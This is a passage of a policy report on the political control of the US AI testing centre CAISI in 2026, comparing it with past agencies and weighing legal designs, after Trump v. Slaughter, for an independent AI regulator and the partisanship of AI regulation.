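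The new mission may also have helped CAISI survive by giving the centre work that the administration valued. In September 2025 CAISI reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it assessed a newer DeepSeek model. A Republican senator cited both reports when he defended CAISI that June.

### Directors who did not stay

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who thanked Burns and said the department had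 decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the decision came during his onboarding.

If the Post is right, Burns failed a loyalty test in which his past employer counted for more than his qualifications. Some caution is reasonable because a director who has just left a company might go easy on it or hold a grudge against its rivals, but the same is true of people from OpenAI or Google, and few people outside such companies have worked on frontier models. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's research on making models follow human intentions. A government that excludes former employees of a company it is quarrelling with shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and other candidates may decide the job is not worth the risk.

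Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The administration gave no reason, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while keeping that job. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found in early November that there still wasn't one.

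A vacancy weakens an agency because an acting head has less standing to defend it in disputes with other departments or to make long-term commitments. Christina Kinane's *Control without Confirmation* (2021) found evidence that presidents deliberately leave posts empty where they want an agency to do less. Its data cover posts that need Senate approval, which CAISI's directorship does not. Commerce says Raman has been reviewing candidates, so the department may simply be struggling to fill a job that two people left within three months.

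### Secrecy and bypassing

In May 2026, CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models.

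Some secrecy can be justified on security grounds, because a detailed account of how well a model attacks software could help criminals and foreign governments. Senator Ted Budd, the Republican who cited the DeepSeek reports, accepted the need to protect critical systems. But his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on its findings.

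The halt was not complete, since NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. The public can therefore read CAISI's criticism of a recent Chinese model but not its findings on the American models that many more Americans use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had also not released the text of a voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Gold's (2026) *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* reported that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much influence the industry had over the framework.

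An administration can also bypass an agency by giving its work to other agencies. The June order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of classified tests of models' hacking ability. Some officials complained to the Journal that this duplicated what CAISI already did. A national security memorandum from the same week named the security officials responsible for handling AI threats and left CAISI out.

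CAISI was also missing from Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched on 14 July to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* names the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon as the departments running it. NDTV reports that the White House also named the Commerce Department as a participant, but not CAISI. CAISI's absence is weaker evidence that the White House was bypassing the centre than the loss of the hacking tests, because Gold Eagle does not assess AI models and CAISI had no obvious claim to run it.

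### Closer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies across the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As part of this change, CAISI was renamed for a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA hurried to change its communications and digital systems. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon also renamed its AI office and said existing programmes would continue. CAISI's listed tasks stayed mostly the same, and the new name probably took up some of its time but had little other effect.

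A change in reporting lines could matter more. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to the broadcaster CNA, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross had already told CAISI to stop publishing, and critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

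Some of the reporting is more favourable. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing and research continued as before, and the Journal also found that internal evaluations went on. Some observers told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer also reports that CAISI is likely to have a "crucial" part in the new testing framework.

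Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer says the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. But UK AISI has much more money and staff, and companies publish its results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately. Access to the president's advisers would strengthen CAISI if they acted on its findings, but in the clearest test so far, in June 2026, they did not.

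### Using government power against one company at a time

That test came during a long dispute between the administration and Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of the company's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Pentagon head Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The law behind such designations is mainly meant to exclude suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems, but Anthropic had disagreed with the Pentagon over contract terms. By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

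In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the department told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The models were off the market for nearly three weeks before Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

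CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Wiles, who had rarely dealt with AI policy, became involved after Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

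The security concern was real, since Mythos can carry out cyberattacks. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model in this period. The June directive is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation than the Pentagon's designation, which followed directly from Anthropic's refusal.

In both cases, though, officials acted against a particular company without a published standard, so other developers could not learn how to avoid the same treatment. Five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models. Selective action can also damage testing. A company that fears a sudden ban has less reason to show a government tester its worst results, and one with good connections may expect to persuade officials not to act on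 them. In 2026 the administration intervened more in frontier AI than it had before, but officials close to the president made the decisions and the specialists at CAISI had little say.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981–83

CAISI cannot fine anyone, so it has no enforcement record to measure, but older regulators do. Ronald Reagan's administration thought environmental rules cost businesses too much and wanted the states to do more of the work. In 1981 Reagan put Anne Gorsuch in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). She broke up its enforcement office, cut its budget and preferred negotiating with companies to suing them.

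Enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency fell quickly after Anne Gorsuch became administrator in May 1981, although the statutes hardly changed. In her first year, regional offices sent 79 per cent fewer cases to headquarters than in the year before, and headquarters sent 69 per cent fewer to the Justice Department, according to *History of US Presidential Assaults on Modern Environmental Health Protection* (Fredrickson et al., 2018). Counts by fiscal year show a smaller fall in cases sent to the Justice Department, from 210 in 1980 to 112 in 1982, partly because fiscal years do not line up with her arrival.

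In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven federal agencies, including the EPA, through the late Carter and early Reagan years, and looked for shifts after new appointments, budget changes, laws and congressional hearings. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointing a new leader made a difference more often than any other tool. On this evidence, the turnover at the top of CAISI matters more than its changes of name.

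Career staff can resist for a time. In an earlier study of the EPA's clean air programme, Wood found that enforcement at first moved in the opposite direction from what Reagan wanted. He concluded that politicians have limited control over an agency with ample resources and staff who are eager to use them. CAISI's staff may be eager, but $10 million a year is not ample funding.

Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 after a fight with Congress over documents on toxic waste. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, and referrals to the Justice Department rose to 251 in fiscal 1984, above their 1980 level. The EPA recovered quickly because its legal powers were intact and many of its experienced staff were still there.

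### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

The Trump administration went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers and bank customers. The administration argued that the bureau had exceeded its authority, burdened lawful businesses and duplicated the work of the states. In February 2025 Trump dismissed its director and made his budget chief, Russell Vought, acting head. Vought told staff to stop supervising companies and closed the headquarters. In April the bureau said it would halve its examinations of companies, and it sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. It also dropped about twenty lawsuits.

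Congress had let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not cut its funding through the annual budget. This depended on the director requesting the money. Vought requested nothing for the following quarter, saying the bureau already held more than $700 million. Congress then lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 per cent. Late in 2025 the administration's lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve had no profits from which to pay the bureau. A judge rejected the argument, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

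The employees' union and other groups challenged the dismissals in court, pointing out that 200 people could not perform the tasks the law requires of the bureau. A trial judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August 2025, but the full appeals court withdrew that ruling in December and agreed to rehear the case. The litigation kept most of the staff on the payroll through 2025, often with little to do. CAISI has no list of statutory duties, so its employees and allies would have much weaker grounds for a lawsuit. It is also smaller, which makes it easier to empty through resignations alone.

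### Why experts leave, and how long it takes to replace them

Specialists often leave after an election without anyone dismissing them. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) reports that departures of senior career officials rose after presidential elections between 1988 and 2011. The effect was stronger at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The study also found signs that some less senior executives stayed longer, hoping to move into the vacant posts. No president in those years attempted cuts on the scale of 2025, so the study probably understates what a determined administration can do.

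An agency can also lose expertise even when its staff stay. In *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), Mark Richardson used a survey of federal executives to study what happens when political appointees take over decisions that career officials used to influence. Officials become more inclined to leave, and those who remain have less reason to learn their subject well. This suggests that the events of June 2026 may have harmed CAISI in a way that would not show up in staff numbers. Evaluating a frontier model is demanding work, and staff who see a decision made without their results may put less effort into the next evaluation.

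An agency that loses many of its staff can take years to rebuild. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the affected employees left instead of relocating. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff numbers and productivity fell sharply and took about two years to recover. Even then, most of the workforce was new and less experienced. The EPA's staff fell by 17 per cent, from about 13,100 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983, and did not pass its 1980 level until 1987. NIST has lost the same proportion of its staff since January 2025.

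Two to four years is a long time in AI because models change so quickly, but this also makes detailed knowledge of old models less valuable, so a testing centre may need to replace much of its knowledge anyway. Britain built an institute with more than 100 technical staff from almost nothing in the few years after 2023. CAISI would have to recruit with far less money, and applicants would know that of its last two permanent directors, one stayed four days and the other three months.

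## Can the law protect an AI regulator from political control?

No law protected CAISI's directors from dismissal. For most of the last century, Congress guarded against that risk in other industries by creating independent commissions whose members the president could not fire at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for one commission, and its reasoning probably applies to any federal regulator that can write or enforce rules. Anyone designing an American AI regulator now has to look for another way to protect its independence.

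### The independent commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, is the standard example. Congress created it in 1914 with five members, who serve seven-year terms that end in different years. No more than three may belong to the same party. Members also had removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

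These features depend on each other. If every commissioner serves a full term, a president fills about three of the five seats in four years, so a new president can't appoint a majority immediately. The party limit keeps at least two seats for people outside the majority party, who can object publicly. Removal protection stops a new president from getting around both by dismissing everyone at once. Even so, the president chooses the chair and strongly influences the budget, and the FTC's priorities have always shifted between administrations.

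### Why legislators give up control

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) explains why politicians would create an agency that they cannot easily direct. A majority that expects to lose power eventually may accept less control over the agency now so that its opponents will have less when they inherit it. Those opponents usually have enough votes to bargain over its design, and they ask for procedures that will slow down an agency they never wanted. Moe concluded that American agencies are not designed to be effective.

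David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) found that, among agencies created after the Second World War, Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency from presidential control when its majority disagreed with the sitting president. Presidents tend to resist, since voters hold them responsible for the whole government. By this logic, the Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 has a strong motive to insulate an AI regulator, and Trump has a motive to veto the bill.

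Lewis also counted 62 per cent of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 as terminated, and found that the risk of termination rose when an agency's opponents gained power. In a 2004 study he found that insulated agencies lasted longer than others. That may be partly because Congress insulates the agencies that already have the most durable support. An agency can also survive without being effective, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2025 when its staff were left idle. And the agencies Lewis studied operated while the courts still upheld removal protection for commissions.

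### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two members from each party. In March Trump dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance.

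Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, and the justices upheld the same removal protection that Slaughter invoked. They reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and therefore outside the president's executive power.

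The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reversed that position on 29 June by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it so that they answer to him. He identified three FTC powers as executive: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging cases in-house, and suing in federal court. He wrote that *Humphrey's* survives only in its observation that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under this rule, and the Court overruled anything more that might have been left of it.

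Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the government around *Humphrey's*. She warned that the other features of a commission do little without removal protection. A president can defeat the party limit by firing the other party's members, cut long terms short and even leave a commission with only its chair. The FTC was down to two members when the Court ruled.

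The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, differently. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, saying he had cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the same day as its FTC decision, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the justices upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Its forerunners, the First and Second Banks of the United States, were never fully under presidential control. The law firm Paul, Weiss also points to the Federal Reserve's unique role in monetary policy. An AI commission would struggle to claim the same exception because it has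 no predecessor from the founding era.

### What an AI commission could still do independently

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it said that an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. By contrast, Chief Justice Roberts cited an earlier case that treated powers of "an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to Congress. The table applies these statements to the jobs an AI commission might do. Its answers are inferences from the opinion, because no court has yet ruled on such a commission.

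| Function | Could removal protection survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Advising Congress | Very probably | It helps the legislature and binds nobody |
| Publishing findings | Probably | It informs the public, unless a finding itself triggers a ban or penalty |
| Testing models that companies submit voluntarily | Probably | It gathers information without compelling anyone |
| Testing with a power to demand access | Doubtful | It compels private companies, although Congress can also demand information |
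| Hearing appeals and nothing else | Unsettled | The Court left specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, for another day |
| Writing binding rules | Almost certainly not | The Court called this power executive |
| Investigating violations, fining and suing | Almost certainly not | The Court called these powers executive too |

If a commission has even one executive power, its commissioners might all lose their protection from dismissal, since the surviving exception covers only agencies that have none. If Congress put a testing laboratory and an enforcement division under the same commissioners, the president could probably dismiss those commissioners. Two separate bodies would be safer, with a protected one testing models and publishing the results, and an ordinary agency under the president writing and enforcing the rules. A hostile president could ignore the findings, but would find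 it harder to suppress them the way the White House did when it told CAISI to stop publishing.

Even the protected half would be somewhat vulnerable to political control. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president. A tester that mainly serves government departments, as CAISI does, therefore has a weaker legal claim to independence than one that reports to Congress. The executive branch also controls the security clearances that testers need for work on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

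The law on staff below the commissioners is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling does not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under an agency head, and that it may affect civil servants' protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the opinion were exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Separately, the administration adopted a rule in 2026 that removes the usual protections against dismissal from tens of thousands of positions. Staff protections may matter as much to an AI regulator as the commissioners' tenure, because experienced testers are hard to replace.

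Congress also has to consider what would happen if the Supreme Court struck down an AI commission's protection from presidential control. In earlier cases the justices removed only the invalid protection and left the agency's powers in place. Legislators who meant to create an independent commission could therefore end up with a powerful one that the president directs. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that such powers are hard for Congress to take back. Congress can grant them by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto their repeal.

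### Procedures that make control harder

Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, so that a commission cannot act with too few members, or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party needs votes from the minority party. The Senate could then deny a commission its quorum by refusing to confirm new members. These rules would limit a president who wanted to use an AI commission against a particular company.

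A quorum rule would do little to protect an AI commission from a president who wanted it to do nothing, and could even help him. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 because Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox. An AI commission that lost its quorum in the same way could not approve a new standard until the president nominated someone and the Senate confirmed the nominee.

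Statutory deadlines address inaction more directly, because courts can order an agency to meet them. But courts can rarely make an unwilling agency do the work well.

### A private board with a public supervisor

Another approach is to put the independent board outside the government. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would oversee DeepMind and other AI companies. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of the body's funding. Companies would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release.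 Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

The Trump administration's own watchdog plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, would have the new body report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The president can now dismiss the SEC's members too, so the supervisor would not be independent. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that independence would come from the private board, whose members the president could not remove. He would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber those from industry, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors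 and 10 from the industry. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. As Thomas explains, the body's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have suggested that the agency supervising it must be able to edit them. The SEC can already add to or delete the rules of the private bodies it supervises. A hostile administration could therefore block or rewrite AI safety rules without dismissing any board members. Thomas would require the supervising agency to give reasons, take public comments and face review in court.

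Calling a regulator private may not protect it from political control either. Congress described the board that oversees company auditors as a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appointed its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down its members' special protection against removal. The more control the government has over an AI board's appointments, the greater the risk of the same result. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, introduces a paper on this question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas.

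A private board would also depend heavily on the companies it oversees. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to banks' payments to the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let company money pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. They would also require companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but not as a substitute for public oversight. That seems right for frontier AI, where a few companies would supply the money, the models and much of the expertise.

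### Congress, judges, Britain and Brussels

A body that reports to Congress would be safer from the president. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss him. But because Congress can remove him, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that he cannot exercise executive power. An AI testing office on this model could publish reports but could not order a company to withdraw a model. It would also depend on Congress for funding. The Office of Technology Assessment advised legislators on technical questions from the 1970s until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it.

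Federal judges still have secure tenure, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that relies on them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a plan in which only the Commerce Department could ask for a model's suspension and only a federal judge could order it. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This would protect Anthropic and its rivals from a sudden ban like the one of June 2026, but it would not help if political pressure kept Commerce from going to court. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST, which is part of Commerce, write the safety standards.

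In Britain, Parliament can give a regulator its own statute, board and protected terms of office, and no court can strike these down. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is one of these arm's-length bodies, but UK AISI is not. Ministers do not direct such bodies from day to day, but they still have considerable influence over them. In January 2025 they pushed out the chair of the competition regulator, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted the regulator to focus more on economic growth. His interim replacement had once run Amazon's British business. A government with a majority can also pass a law abolishing the whole body.

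The European Union's AI Office has enforcement power behind it but no legal independence. It is part of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently, but it does not separate the AI Office from the Commission's leadership. EU treaties protect commissioners from instructions by national governments, so an election in one country cannot change the office's management. Political pressure could still come from within the Commission, because it also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the affected companies are based.

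### Whether insulation is desirable

Shielding regulators from political control also protects those who are wrong. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), written for a legal group that supports limits on government, argues that removal protection created officials who could make policy and bring cases with "no meaningful check on their power". The U.S. Supreme Court majority said that voters need to know whom to blame, and that agencies insulated from the president often become more obedient to Congress. Protected commissioners were not always neutral experts, either. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey owed his post largely to party loyalty and had ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated.

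Sotomayor answered that presidents always had other means of control and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody held these officials accountable, but it does not help a new president who thinks a policy is mistaken. Such disagreements will be common in AI because rules go out of date quickly. Protected commissioners might defend an outdated rule long after voters had rejected it.

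The objection is much weaker for officials who only test models and publish the results, because they can embarrass an elected government but cannot overrule it. The constitutional line in *Slaughter* therefore happens to fall near a sensible political one, where protected officials establish what a model can do and elected officials decide how to respond.

### When safeguards help the next government evade them

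Formal safeguards can also help the people they were meant to restrain. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models this idea mathematically for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. The paper does not cover the regulation of AI companies, and Peterson does not test the model with data.

In the model, one government sets up safeguards, institutions then adopt AI systems with standard procedures for checking decisions, and a successor government inherits both. The successor may want to abuse power while appearing to obey the law. Each proposed action either passes the checks or triggers a closer look. Clear and consistent checks make open violations easier to catch, but they also let the successor learn which questionable actions will pass. Peterson finds that once the checks deter blatant abuse, standardising them further can increase the danger.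 Later governments may also find the system hard to dismantle.

An AI regulator could face a similar problem. Suppose a statute requires it to run a fixed set of tests, publish a report and give reasons for its decisions. A hostile director could do all of this on time while choosing tests that every current model passes. Peterson's model gives weight to outside access, review and remedies, which for an AI regulator could include letting independent researchers examine how officials chose the tests and letting them challenge a decision not to investigate. Peterson doesn't recommend abandoning clear procedures, which courts and the public need to spot violations.

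## Is AI regulation becoming partisan, and does that block it?

Any legal protection for an American AI regulator has to pass Congress, usually with votes from both parties, and polarisation makes those votes harder to get. So far, Republican and Democratic voters hold fairly similar views on AI. State legislators have agreed on the risks but disagreed about what to do about them, and party leaders and large donors are pushing for several different approaches.

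### What voters think

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm. But eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, want the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

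YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap around the start of June, when 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Because different pollsters asked the questions, the results don't show that Republicans became less worried over the summer.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Opinion differed more by people's expectations of AI than by party. Among those who expected its impact to be very negative, 83 per cent said the government had done too little, compared with 43 per cent of those who expected it to be very positive.

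Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The most likely explanation is Trump's return to the White House, since a Democrat can want stricter rules and still doubt that his officials would apply them well. If so, the parties may switch again whenever the presidency passes from one to the other.

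In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested more specific preferences in a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

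Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation, or roughly 56 per cent against 44. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter of that size. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Respondents' self-described position on the left or right made no difference to their support for regulation in general or to the kind they preferred.

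The seven-country survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it offers little evidence of public opinion on testing frontier models. Its proposals also had no political sponsors, whereas in real politics voters learn that one party supports a bill and the other opposes it, and many then follow their own party. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, which suggests that voters have not yet split along party lines on a large scale.

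### How state legislators came to disagree

The best evidence on legislators comes from the states, which began passing AI laws while Congress was still forming committees. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey with case studies of laws enacted between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021, the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could identify, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators.

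At that time the parties agreed about the problem. Almost two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between parties, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about remedies. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry, and only 38 per cent favoured formal regulation, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI, which is what a testing institute provides. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed smaller differences.

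The case studies show how legislators voted on actual bills.

| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review interview videos | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decided who got an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans against |
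| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their AI systems and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues explain these votes with four "partisan triggers", choices that can lead legislators to fall back on party loyalty. The triggers are how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the bill belongs to.

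In Idaho, supporters first presented the bill as a protection against racial bias. Opponents replied that the software did not consider race, and that the existing bail system was a more serious injustice. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. He dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed without opposition. Because the transparency problem was new and technical, legislators had no party position to defend.

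Illinois shows that changing the policy tool can weaken bipartisan support. In 2019, Republicans accepted a duty to notify job applicants, but two years later some of them rejected a duty to report data on race, although the state had no means of enforcing it. The parties may have agreed in 2019 for different reasons. Democrats could treat notification as a step towards stronger rules, while Republicans could see it as a way to make AI in hiring acceptable and avoid those rules.

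Colorado's two debates drew very different witnesses. In 2021 ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. A year later six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only a trade association and one developer, Clearview AI, testified against it. Police and other users of the technology were divided. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

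Businesses sometimes wanted regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft Idaho's law because software that leads courts to release more people without bail threatens its members' income. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to, so support from an established industry can win votes that civil rights groups cannot.

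The last trigger is the policy area. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it did not turn into another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement.

One study argues that the opportunity for bipartisan laws narrowed after 2022 because AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, developers organised their lobbying better, and legislators moved from disclosure rules to more demanding ones. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly because its data end before these changes and cover only bills that passed.

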